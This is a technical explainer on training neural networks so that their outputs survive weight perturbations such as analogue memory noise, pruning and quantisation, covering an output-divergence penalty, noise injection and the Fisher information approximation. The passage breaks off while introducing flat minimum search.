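# Training neural networks to keep their outputs when their weights are perturbed

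## Ways in which a network's weights can change after training

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of stored numbers, its weights. Training finds values for the weights, usually as 32-bit numbers on a digital computer, but the network people later use often has slightly different ones. Engineers round the weights to fewer bits to save memory, delete the small ones, or store them in physical devices that hold each value only approximately. Several training methods aim to keep the network's behavior the same after such changes. One of them runs each training example through the network twice, once with the current weights and once with a copy whose weights have added noise, and adds a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the two outputs.

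A classifier with weights w takes an input x, such as an image, and assigns a probability p_w(y|x) to each possible label y. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. A language model is also a classifier in this sense, where x is the text so far and y is the next token (a word or piece of a word). A *weight perturbation* is any vector δ added to the weights, with one entry δ_j for each weight w_j. The network with weights w is the *clean network*, and the same network with weights w + δ is its *perturbed copy*.

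Small changes to a network's weights can ruin its accuracy. In *Neural Network Compression for Noisy Storage Devices*, Isik, Choi and colleagues (2021) simulated storing the weights of a ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, in analogue phase-change memory, whose cells can each hold a continuous value. The network had correctly labelled 95.1% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. With no protection against the cells' errors, its accuracy fell to 10%, the level expected from guessing. Storing each weight in 64 cells and averaging them raised accuracy only to 27.1%, and reaching 94.2% took 512 cells per weight. Digital storage at two bits per cell needs only 16 cells to hold a 32-bit weight without error. All the arithmetic in the simulation was digital, so errors in the weights caused the whole loss.

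### Analogue memory and its errors

Designers accept such errors mainly to save energy, though Isik and colleagues do so to save memory cells. A conventional computer keeps memory and processor apart, and *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes moving data between them as a growing limit on speed and energy efficiency. The problem is acute for neural networks because every layer multiplies a large matrix of weights by a vector of inputs.

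Analogue in-memory computing multiplies inputs by weights in the same devices that store the weights. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a device at one crossing in a grid of wires and applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. Each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage (Ohm's law), and the currents in a column add up (Kirchhoff's law). The total current in column j is therefore Σ_i G_ij V_i, one entry of the matrix-vector product. Conductances cannot be negative, so chips commonly represent a weight as the difference between two of them.

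The possible energy savings are large. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites an analogue design that reached 128 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 5 trillion for digital multiplication at the same supply voltage. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) quotes projections that whole systems would have 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100, a digital processor common in data centres, for models small enough to fit on the arrays.

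Analogue circuits are less precise than digital ones, which use discrete values to hide the imperfections of their components. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) lists nonlinearity, saturation, leakage, crosstalk and noise among the faults that accumulate during an analogue computation. These faults differ between devices because of manufacturing, and they change with conditions such as temperature. In a simulation by Karfakis and Gupta of resistive memory (another technology that stores values as conductances), the image classifier ViT-B/16 fell from 84.5% to 37.4% accuracy one day after programming, and the language model Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to chance on the multiple-choice tests they used. Some of that loss comes from the simulated chip's 6-bit converters, which round and clip column currents when turning them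 back into digital numbers. Converter error changes the signals between layers, not the weights, so it does not have the form w + δ.

Phase-change memory appears in many experiments on weight noise. A cell consists of a small volume of material between two electrodes. The material conducts well when crystalline and poorly when amorphous. A strong current pulse melts part of it, which then cools into the amorphous state. A controller can set the conductance anywhere over a range of more than two orders of magnitude by adjusting the size of the amorphous region. It usually does this by trial, reading the cell after each pulse and then pulsing it again.

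*Bayes2IMC* (2024) attributes the resulting errors to three physical processes. Crystallisation is partly random, so the cell's conductance ends up only near its target, an error called programming error or write noise. Low-frequency electrical fluctuations disturb each reading by a smaller amount. The amorphous material also relaxes slowly after programming, so the conductance drifts downwards.

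### Kinds of weight perturbation

Whether a method that works against one perturbation should also work against another depends on the size of δ, whether δ is random, whether it pushes weights in a particular direction, and how long one value of it lasts.

| Perturbation | δ for weight w_j | Random? | Average direction | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, fixed size | draw from N(0, σ²) | yes | none | the experimenter's choice |
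| Gaussian noise, scaled to the layer | draw from N(0, η²W_max²) | yes | none | the experimenter's choice |
| Magnitude pruning | −w_j if the weight is small, otherwise 0 | no | towards zero | permanent |
| Quantisation | Q(w_j) − w_j | no | close to none over many weights | permanent |
| Programming error | depends on the target value | yes | biased, unless the controller corrects for it | until the next writing |
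| Read noise | depends on the stored value | yes | none | new at each read |
| Drift | grows with time since writing | partly | towards zero | grows until the next writing |

Gaussian noise of fixed size is the easiest change to analyse. Every δ_j is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Isik and colleagues tested it as the noise of a hypothetical storage device, and the accuracy of their unprotected ResNet-18 dropped sharply at a σ of about 0.005. Such noise is largest relative to the small weights, which are most of the weights in a trained network, and it changes the sign of many of them. When Isik and colleagues stored each sign separately and without error, the number of phase-change cells needed for 94% accuracy fell from 512 per weight to 32.

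On analogue hardware, the size of the noise varies by layer. The mapping from weights to conductances assigns a device's highest reliable conductance, G_max, to the largest absolute weight in each layer, W_max, so a conductance error of a given size becomes a weight error proportional to W_max. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2019) therefore set the standard deviation of their noise to η · W_max in each layer. They measured a typical conductance error of 0.94 microsiemens on a range of 25 microsiemens, which gives η = 3.8%.

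Which networks are robust depends on which of the two Gaussian models is used. Doubling all the weights in a layer halves the relative size of fixed noise but doesn't change the relative size of scaled noise. With scaled noise, a single outlier raises W_max and therefore the error of every other weight in the layer. To prevent this, Joshi and colleagues clipped the weights throughout training.

Magnitude pruning sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, so δ_j = −w_j for a pruned weight and δ_j = 0 for any other. This change is deterministic. Each entry of δ is small because only small weights are removed, which led Isik and colleagues to conjecture that training with Gaussian noise might also protect against pruning. But pruning always shortens the weight vector, since ‖w + δ‖² = ‖w‖² − ‖δ‖², whereas independent Gaussian noise on d weights increases its squared norm on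 average, to ‖w‖² + dσ².

Quantisation replaces each weight w_j by a nearby value Q(w_j) from a small set. The simplest scheme picks the nearest value, so if the values are s apart, no weight within their range moves by more than s/2. With 4 bits there are 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −W_max to W_max and the weights are spread evenly over that range, the root-mean-square error is about 3.8% of W_max. The device noise of Joshi and colleagues is the same size, and they put the effective precision of their devices at roughly 4 bits. But rounding errors, unlike device noise, have an upper limit and are the same on every machine. Joshi and colleagues saw no reason to expect that a network trained to withstand rounding would also withstand random errors.

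Device noise is the least regular kind, because both its mean and its spread depend on the value in the cell. Isik and colleagues modeled it with measurements from an array of phase-change cells programmed with pulses of 31 different strengths, more than 1,000 cells for each. The results for a given pulse were roughly Gaussian, but neither their mean nor their standard deviation was a linear function of pulse strength. Over most of the range, one can correct the mean by choosing the pulse whose average result is the wanted value, which leaves an error with mean zero and a spread that still varies with the weight. Read noise also varies with the weight, and *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) models its short-term part as growing with the square root of the weight's magnitude.

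Reading a cell many times averages out the fast part of the read noise but not the programming error, which stays until the cell is rewritten. Storing the weight in r separate cells reduces both, by a factor of √r if the errors are independent. This is why using 512 cells per weight could restore the ResNet-18's accuracy, although using that many defeats the purpose of analogue storage.

A device's conductance G drifts as G(t) = G(t₀)(t/t₀)^(−ν), where t₀ is the time of a first measurement after programming and ν averages about 0.06 in the devices of Joshi and colleagues. At that average, conductance falls by about a fifth between 25 and 1,000 seconds after programming. When they left drift uncorrected, a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.75% to chance within about 1,000 seconds. Much of this damage is easy to repair with one scaling factor per layer, which corrects the average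 shrinkage but not the differences in ν between devices.

When an error stays the same for the life of a chip, engineers can measure the chip and retrain the network to suit it, but then every chip needs its own training run. Joshi and colleagues instead trained once, in software, with a new random δ at each step, so that one set of weights could be used on many chips.

### Accuracy and output divergence

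The obvious measure of robustness is *accuracy under perturbation*, the share of test inputs that the perturbed copy labels correctly. For pruning or quantisation, this is a single number. For random noise, it varies with the draw, so experimenters report an average over many draws. With programming error, each chip keeps a single draw, so some chips can be inaccurate even when the average is high. A second measure, the *accuracy lost*, is the clean network's accuracy minus its accuracy under perturbation.

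The third, *output divergence*, compares the two output distributions directly and needs no correct labels. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over the labels it is

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The KL divergence D_KL(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. If p gives two labels the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and q gives them 0.6 and 0.4, then D_KL(p ‖ q) is 0.23 and D_KL(q ‖ p) is 0.31, using natural logarithms. To measure robustness, one computes D_KL(p ‖ q) with p from the clean network and q from the perturbed copy on the same input, then averages over inputs and, if the perturbation δ is random, over draws of δ.

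These measures can rank two networks differently. Suppose that networks A and B each sort 100 images into two classes, always giving a probability of 0.8 to the class they favour and 0.2 to the other. After perturbation, A misclassifies five images that it had classified correctly. B misclassifies ten that it had classified correctly, and correctly classifies nine that it had misclassified. Each changed answer adds 0.83 to the sum of the divergences, and unchanged answers add nothing.

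| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under perturbation | Accuracy lost | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 0.04 |
| B | 85% | 84% | 1 point | 0.16 |

By accuracy lost, B is the more robust of the two. By either of the other measures it is A.

In practice, answers that become right often offset answers that become wrong, which makes a network like B look better than it is. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after quantisation with six schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, yet with some schemes as many as 13.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. A model's two best options tend to lie closer together when its answer is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often than right ones, which helps explain why the gains can offset the losses.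 In one 4-bit model, 13.2% of the wrong answers on a general-knowledge test changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

KL divergence does not count changed answers either. The shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 leaves the answer unchanged, while a shift from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 reverses it with a divergence of only 0.0008. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined this problem in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. It compared pairs of results from different models and texts whose rates of changed decisions differed by at least 10%. In 11% of the pairs, the copy with the smaller KL divergence had changed more decisions. When total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) was used instead, this happened in 1% of the pairs.

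A network with a small divergence can still perform badly. A classifier that gives every label the same probability for every input, however its weights change, has zero divergence but is useless. Even when the original model works, a copy can diverge from it by correcting its errors as well as by adding new ones. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) reports that on programming tasks, KL divergence from the original model was a poor guide both to which quantised model to choose and to which of its responses were correct.

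## The output-divergence penalty and how it is computed

Isik and colleagues first used the KL divergence to judge how well they had recovered a network from noisy storage. The original weights w were fixed, and the aim was to turn the contents of the memory cells into weights that gave nearly the same outputs. They then put the same divergence into the training loss, where w itself can change, so that training could find weights that suffer less from errors. They call this robust training, and its loss is

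L(w) = E_{x,y}[−log p_w(y|x)] + λ E_{x,δ}[D_KL(p_w(·|x) ‖ p_{w+δ}(·|x))].

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual task loss of a classifier. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the clean network gives to the correct label y, averaged over the training examples. The second term is the output-divergence penalty, weighted by λ, which uses the noise δ but not the label y.

Other methods also add a weighted robustness term to a task loss. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adds a measure of the network's sensitivity, and *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) adds terms derived from a theoretical analysis. The loss of Isik and colleagues differs from both in comparing the network with a randomly perturbed copy of itself.

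### One training step

The loss leads to the following procedure for each batch of training examples.

1. Run the batch through the clean network and keep the output probabilities p_w(·|x).
2. Draw δ, one random number for each weight, and add it to w.
3. Run the same batch through the perturbed copy. If training crops or flips images at random, both passes need the same crops and flips, or the penalty will include differences that have nothing to do with the weights.
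4. Compute the cross-entropy from the clean outputs and the labels, and the divergence from the two sets of outputs. Average each over the batch, multiply the divergence by λ and add the two.
5. Backpropagate, which means computing the derivative of this total with respect to every weight. Since δ is a constant, a small change in w changes w + δ by the same amount, and the derivatives from the two passes add up.
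6. Discard δ and move w a small step in the direction that lowers the total.

The perturbed copy exists only during training, so the finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one.

As an example, suppose that for some image the clean network gives three classes the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the perturbed copy gives them (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The divergence is

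0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 = 0.085.

With λ = 0.5 the total loss for this image is 0.357 + 0.5 × 0.085, or about 0.40.

### The published settings

Isik and colleagues applied the method to the ResNet-18 described above and to ResNet-50, a larger classifier with about 25 million weights. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-50, they started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and retrained it briefly with the penalty.

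| Setting | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Passes through the training data | up to 350 | up to 20 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of δ | 0.006 or 0.01 | 0.006 or 0.01 |

In their 2021 paper, Isik and colleagues write the noise as N(0, 0.006) and N(0, 0.01). The second number in this notation is usually a variance, but here it is a standard deviation, since they label the same experiments σ = 0.006 and σ = 0.01 in the 2023 journal version. Reading the numbers as variances would make the noise seem at least ten times as strong as it was. They chose these levels to match the errors they expected from storage. Noise of this size noticeably lowers an unprotected network's accuracy without making the network useless. The accuracy of one of their ordinarily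 trained ResNet-18s fell from 95.7% to 82.9% at σ = 0.01, and to 10.9% at σ = 0.02.

The penalty did not reduce either network's accuracy when the weights were unperturbed. ResNet-18's clean accuracy was 95.6% after training with σ = 0.006 and 95.5% with σ = 0.01, compared with 95.1% after ordinary training. ResNet-50's stayed at 76.6%. Isik and colleagues give results only for λ = 0.5, so they do not show how much the results depend on that value.

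### Choices in the computation

Isik and colleagues do state the direction of the divergence, with the clean network as the first argument. In the example above, the reverse divergence D_KL(p_{w+δ} ‖ p_w) is 0.092, close to the 0.085 in their direction. The two values can differ much more when the outputs are further apart. If the clean network gives two labels probability 0.5 each and the copy gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.61 in their direction and 0.64 in the reverse. Their direction heavily penalizes a copy that nearly rules out a label the clean network considers likely, while the reverse heavily penalizes a copy that puts high probability on a label the clean network considers unlikely.

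They do not say whether the derivatives of the divergence pass through the clean network as well as the copy. Taken literally, the loss requires this, because w determines both outputs. But a programmer can also treat the clean outputs as constants, so that only the copy has to adapt. The choice affects the derivatives with respect to the logits, the numbers that the last layer produces and the network converts to probabilities. If p is the clean probabilities and q the perturbed ones, the derivative of the divergence with respect to the perturbed logits is q − p, which in the example is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Training moves against the derivative, so it raises the copy's first logit and lowers the others, bringing q closer to p. The derivative with respect to the clean logits is p_i[ln(p_i/q_i) − D_KL(p ‖ q)], or (0.18, −0.10, −0.08), so training lowers the clean network's first logit and raises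 the others, making that network less confident in the correct class.

The cross-entropy acts against that push. Its derivative with respect to the clean logits is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and at λ = 0.5 the penalty cancels about 30% of the cross-entropy gradient on the first logit. Treating the clean outputs as constants removes this conflict at the logits, but both passes share weights, so an update computed for one always affects the other.

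Isik and colleagues also don't specify the number of noise draws per step, since their formula shows an average over inputs but leaves the average over δ implicit. One draw per batch is enough in principle, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the expected penalty and the errors of successive steps partly cancel. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) uses one draw per batch for a related method. A full training run of ResNet-18 has more than 100,000 steps, so one draw per step would expose the network to that many different perturbations. Using K draws reduces the part of the estimate's variance that comes from the noise by a factor of K, but requires K extra passes.

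With several draws, the loss computes a divergence for each perturbed copy and then averages the divergences. Averaging the copies' outputs first and then computing a single divergence would give a number that is never larger and often smaller, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out. A network could then score well even if every copy had large errors, which matters because a chip holds only one copy.

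Batch normalisation, which both networks use, raises a further problem. It shifts and rescales each channel of a layer's output to a standard mean and variance. To do this, it uses the channel's mean and variance in the current batch during training, and running averages from training afterwards. If the perturbed copy normalises with the statistics of its own batch, the normalisation removes any error that shifts or stretches a whole channel. Fixed averages do not correct such errors, so the penalty would understate the damage to the finished network. The running averages may also become less accurate if the perturbed pass updates them, since they would then mix the statistics of two different networks. Using the clean network's statistics in both passes avoids both problems. Isik and colleagues do not report how they handled this, or whether they added noise to the normalisation's own scale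 and shift parameters.

The penalty roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because each step has two forward passes and two backward passes instead of one of each. Both backward passes are needed even if the penalty treats the clean outputs as constants, since the cross-entropy still requires derivatives through the clean network. Treating them as constants can save memory, though, because the program can finish both passes through the clean network and keep only the output probabilities before starting on the copy. It then doesn't have to hold the intermediate values of both networks at once. Isik and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 experiments on one graphics processor and their ImageNet experiments on two, but they give no training times.

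### Comparison with noise injection

Jacobson and colleagues use a simpler method, noise injection, which they call random weight perturbation. It replaces the whole loss with the task loss of the perturbed copy, E_{x,y,δ}[−log p_{w+δ}(y|x)]. Each step needs only one forward and one backward pass and doesn't use the clean network's outputs. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69.

The two objectives reward different behavior. In the table, the clean output is fixed at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the first class is correct, and the copy's output varies.

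| Output of the perturbed copy | Divergence | Loss with the penalty, λ = 0.5 | Loss with noise injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

In the last row, the noise has made the copy more confident in the right answer. This copy has the lowest noise-injection loss in the table but the highest penalty, because its output is furthest from the clean output. In the second row, the copy has swapped the probabilities of the two wrong classes. The swap does not affect the noise-injection loss, which depends only on the correct class, but it does increase the penalty.

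When the clean network gets an image wrong, the penalty trains the copy to repeat the mistake, and only the task loss penalizes it. The penalty needs no labels, so one could also compute it on unlabelled inputs, though Isik and colleagues used the labelled training set for both terms.

The objectives are nevertheless closely related. For any single example,

−log p_{w+δ}(y|x) = −log p_w(y|x) + log [p_w(y|x) / p_{w+δ}(y|x)].

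The left side is the noise-injection loss, and the first term on the right is the clean cross-entropy. If the labels occur with the probabilities that the clean network assigns, the last term averages to D_KL(p_w ‖ p_{w+δ}), so noise injection and the penalty with λ = 1 give the same expected loss. The two methods differ in that noise injection weights errors by the labels in the data, while the penalty weights them by the clean network's predicted probabilities.

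They also become similar when a network has fitted its training data. If the clean network gives the correct label a probability near 1, the cross-entropy is near zero and the divergence is close to −log p_{w+δ}(y|x). The total loss is then approximately the noise-injection loss multiplied by λ. Image classifiers often reach this state on their training images after hundreds of passes, so the two methods may differ less late in training than their definitions suggest. The difference should persist where even a good network is unsure, as a language model usually is about the next word.

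Isik and colleagues compared robust training with ordinary training without noise, but did not test noise injection on the same networks, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from comparing outputs. Noise injection might do worse than the penalty on clean accuracy, since it never evaluates the unperturbed weights. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, Jacobson and colleagues found that the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 79.3% without noise to 78.9% with weak training noise and 77.1% with the strongest they tried. But their task and noise differ from those of Isik and colleagues, so these figures do not show that the penalty protects clean accuracy better.

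### Networks with constant outputs

A classifier that ignores its input can have zero divergence, so the penalty is useless as an objective on its own. Suppose that every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero unless its input exceeds a high threshold, and that no image reaches the threshold. Small changes to the weights will not switch the units on, and noise on their outgoing connections has no effect because it is multiplied by zero. The output then depends only on the last layer's biases, one per class. If these are equal, each of ten classes gets a probability of 0.1 for every image. Noise of σ = 0.01 on the biases produces an average divergence of less than 0.0001.

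The task loss rules out the constant network. Its cross-entropy is ln 10 = 2.30, whereas a network that fits the training labels has a cross-entropy near zero. At λ = 0.5, the fitted network has the lower total loss as long as its mean divergence is below 2.30/0.5 = 4.6, but at λ = 50 its mean divergence must be below 0.046. A very large λ, or noise too strong for any useful network to withstand, can make the constant network the better solution.

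The network can use a milder form of the same escape at any λ. Halving all the logits in the worked example changes the clean output to (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) and the perturbed one to (0.42, 0.32, 0.26). The answers stay the same, but the divergence drops from 0.085 to 0.025 because both output distributions are flatter. The cross-entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.65, which outweighs the gain unless λ exceeds about 4.8. A falling divergence during training therefore does not necessarily mean that the network's answers have become more stable, and one should also check the task loss and the accuracy under perturbation.

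### Networks with rescaled weights

A second way to lower the penalty leaves the clean outputs exactly as they were, so the task loss can't prevent it. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number c multiplies the mean and the standard deviation of its output by c, and batch normalisation then divides that factor out. If all the layers in question have such normalisation, the weights cw give the same function as the weights w, and

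p_{cw+δ} = p_{w+δ/c}.

Noise with standard deviation σ now does only as much damage as noise with standard deviation σ/c did before. In a ResNet-18, normalisation follows every layer except the last, which for ten classes holds about 5,000 of the 11 million weights. Training can therefore reduce the penalty in this way across nearly the whole network, and noise injection has the same loophole.

Multiplying all the weights by a common factor to make them larger gives no advantage on analogue hardware, because the weight errors grow with the largest weight, as explained above. It would help if the errors had a fixed size regardless of the weights. Scaling also makes no difference to pruning, because it does not change which weights are smallest, or to quantisation when the largest weight sets the range of allowed values.

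One remedy is to scale the training noise with the weights, as Joshi and colleagues did layer by layer. Jacobson and colleagues scale it with the largest weight in each filter (the group of weights that produces one channel) because, they say, simple rescaling then can't reduce the noise's effect. This is true only if the noise's standard deviation is proportional to the weights. Their formula puts the largest weight, not its square, into the variance, so the standard deviation would grow only with the weight's square root. But they describe the noise as a fixed fraction of the weight magnitude, which suggests they meant the standard deviation to be proportional to it.

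Isik and colleagues trained with noise of fixed size, but they also used weight decay, which acts as an additional cost proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. This limits how far rescaling can go. For weak noise, the divergence falls approximately as A/c², where A is its value at c = 1, while the cost of weight decay rises as (μ/2)c²‖w‖², with μ the decay coefficient. The sum of λA/c² and that cost is smallest at

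c = (2λA / (μ‖w‖²))^(1/4).

Because of the fourth root, a 16-fold increase in λ only doubles the scale of the weights. Weight decay therefore limits how much the network can reduce the penalty by scaling up its weights, but does not prevent it from doing so. Isik and colleagues do not report how large their weights became, so scale alone could explain some of their networks' resistance to fixed-size noise. The resistance to pruning they also observed is harder to explain by scale, since multiplying all the weights by a common factor does not protect against pruning.

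## What the penalty controls when perturbations are small

When the noise is weak, the output-divergence penalty is approximately quadratic in δ. The coefficients of the quadratic depend only on the clean network, so they show what training must change to lower the penalty. The derivation uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value, slope and curvature there.

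### The second-order approximation

For one input x, the divergence is an average over labels drawn from the clean network:

D_KL(p_w ‖ p_{w+δ}) = E_{y∼p_w}[log p_w(y|x) − log p_{w+δ}(y|x)].

Let g(y) be the gradient of log p_w(y|x), the vector of its derivatives with respect to the weights. Let H(y) be its Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. To second order in δ,

log p_{w+δ}(y|x) ≈ log p_w(y|x) + δᵀg(y) + ½ δᵀH(y)δ.

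Substituting this into the divergence cancels log p_w(y|x) and leaves

D_KL(p_w ‖ p_{w+δ}) ≈ −δᵀE[g(y)] − ½ δᵀE[H(y)]δ.

The linear term is zero. Since g(y) = ∇p_w(y|x)/p_w(y|x), its average over labels is Σ_y ∇p_w(y|x), the gradient of a sum of probabilities that always equals 1. A zero slope is also expected because the divergence reaches its minimum of zero at δ = 0.

Differentiating g(y) once more gives H(y) = ∇²p_w(y|x)/p_w(y|x) − g(y)g(y)ᵀ. The first part averages to zero for the same reason as before, so E[H(y)] = −E[g(y)g(y)ᵀ]. After averaging over inputs too,

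E_x[D_KL(p_w ‖ p_{w+δ})] ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = E_x E_{y∼p_w(·|x)}[g(y)g(y)ᵀ].

F is the *Fisher information matrix*, with one row and one column for each weight. The formula omits terms of third order and higher in δ. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence gives the same quadratic formula, which is why the two directions gave such similar values (0.085 and 0.092) in the earlier three-class example.

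Published versions of the formula disagree about factors and signs. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, identify F as the Hessian of the KL divergence, so the factor ½ comes from the Taylor expansion. Isik and colleagues omit the ½. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives both E[g(y)g(y)ᵀ] and −E[H(y)] as forms of F, but keeps the minus sign when he rewrites the second form using the Hessian of the loss. The loss is already the negative log probability, so the minus sign should not be there.

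For independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, E[δ_iδ_j] is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise. The expected divergence is therefore

E_δ[½ δᵀFδ] = ½ Σ_{i,j} F_ij E[δ_iδ_j] = ½σ² tr F,

where the trace, tr F, is the sum of the diagonal entries. With its coefficient, the penalty is ½λσ² tr F. In this regime λ and σ matter only through the product λσ², so doubling the noise has the same effect as quadrupling λ. The two training noise levels that Isik and colleagues used, 0.006 and 0.01, then amount to penalties that differ by a factor of 2.8.

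If the noise is scaled to each layer, each layer's part of the trace is multiplied by its own ½η²W_max². Pruning a set S of weights instead gives ½ Σ_{i,j∈S} F_ij w_i w_j, which includes off-diagonal entries of F that don't affect the Gaussian penalty. Two networks with equal traces can therefore respond differently to pruning. A small average divergence also does not rule out a large one for a particular δ.

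### Labels from the network and labels from the data

The labels in the definition of F come from the clean network's own output distribution. Many papers use the training labels y_n instead and compute

F̃ = (1/N) Σ_n g_n g_nᵀ, with g_n = ∇ log p_w(y_n|x_n).

Machine-learning researchers usually call F̃ the *empirical Fisher*. It takes less computation than F because ordinary training already computes derivatives for the training labels. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, F̃ is not a sample estimate of F, because the training labels are not sampled from the network's distribution. Statisticians, however, often use the same name for the matrix with sampled inputs and labels from the model, which is F as defined here.

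The two matrices agree if the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels and there is enough data. Kunstner and colleagues argue that practical networks are unlikely to meet these conditions, and they give simple regression problems in which F̃ badly distorts the curvature.

Isik and colleagues also use training labels to compute what they call the Fisher matrix. They measure each weight's sensitivity by the corresponding diagonal entry of F̃ and store the most sensitive weights in more memory cells. With an average of about one cell per weight and their other protections in place, this raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 from 66.0% to 68.8%. The missing ½ does not change the order of the weights, so it cannot affect this method, but the choice of labels can.

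### A model with one weight

A logistic model with a single weight w shows how good the approximation is. It has two labels, 0 and 1, and gives label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) for input x. For w = 2 and x = 1, p is 0.881.

The derivative of log p_w(y|x) with respect to w is 1 − p = 0.119 for label 1 and −p = −0.881 for label 0. Averaging the squares with the model's own probabilities gives

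F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p) ≈ 0.105.

Noise with σ = 0.1 therefore produces an expected divergence of ½ × 0.01 × 0.105, or about 0.0005. The formula fails when the changes are large enough.

| Change δ | New weight | ½Fδ² | Exact divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| −2 (deletion) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| +2 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The formula underestimates the effect of deleting the weight by more than a third. It also gives the same value for deleting the weight as for doubling it, although deletion does about two and a half times as much damage. These errors arise because the formula uses the value of F at w = 2, but F rises to 0.25 at w = 0 and falls to 0.018 at w = 4. Adding the third-order term of the expansion brings the estimate for deletion to 0.32.

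The empirical Fisher can be a poor approximation even for tiny perturbations. An example with label 1 contributes 0.119² = 0.014 to it, and one with label 0 contributes 0.881² = 0.776. The average equals the true Fisher, 0.105, only if 88% of the training labels are 1. If all the labels are 1, the empirical Fisher is about one-seventh of the true value.

### How training can lower the trace

For a classifier that turns logits z_y into probabilities, the diagonal entries of F have a simple form:

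F_ii = E_x[Var_{y∼p_w(·|x)}(∂z_y/∂w_i)].

The entry for weight w_i measures how unevenly a change in that weight moves the labels' logits, with each label counted in proportion to its clean probability. A change that raises all the logits equally adds nothing to the penalty, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Training can lower this variance by making the logits less sensitive to the weights or by making the clean network more confident, since the variance is close to zero when one label has nearly all the probability. Only the second works in the logistic model, because at x = 1 noise δ moves the logit by exactly δ whatever w is. Lowering the penalty there therefore takes a larger weight and a more extreme probability. In the earlier example, halving the logits made the outputs flatter, but the penalty still fell because the error in the logits also shrank. A low penalty can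 therefore come with either more or less confident outputs.

The same expansion clarifies the relation to noise injection. Averaged over weak noise, the task loss of the perturbed copy is

E_δ[L(w + δ)] ≈ L(w) + ½σ² tr H_L,

where L is the cross-entropy on the training data and H_L is its Hessian. Noise injection penalises tr H_L, while the output-divergence penalty with λ = 1 penalises tr F. In a classifier, the difference H_L − F consists of second derivatives of the logits, each multiplied by an error in a predicted probability. Kunstner and colleagues bound this difference by the size of the errors, and it vanishes if the network fits the labels perfectly. This agrees with the earlier finding that the two methods become similar late in training. In the logistic model H_L and F are equal whatever the labels, because the logit is linear in w.

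### Flat minimum search

Researchers looked for weights that could change without changing the output long before analogue accelerators gave them a practical reason to. In *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) wanted networks that would do well on new data. They argued that if a large region of weight space gives nearly the same low error, a point in it takes few bits to specify, and that a network that can be specified in few bits is less likely to overfit.

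This is an application of the minimum-description-length principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest total message for the model and the data together. Their algorithm, flat minimum search, places a box around w with half-width Δw_i along each weight's axis. The box must be small enough that, for any change δ inside it, the outputs o_k satisfy

Σ_k (o_k(w + δ) − o_k(w))² ≤ ε.

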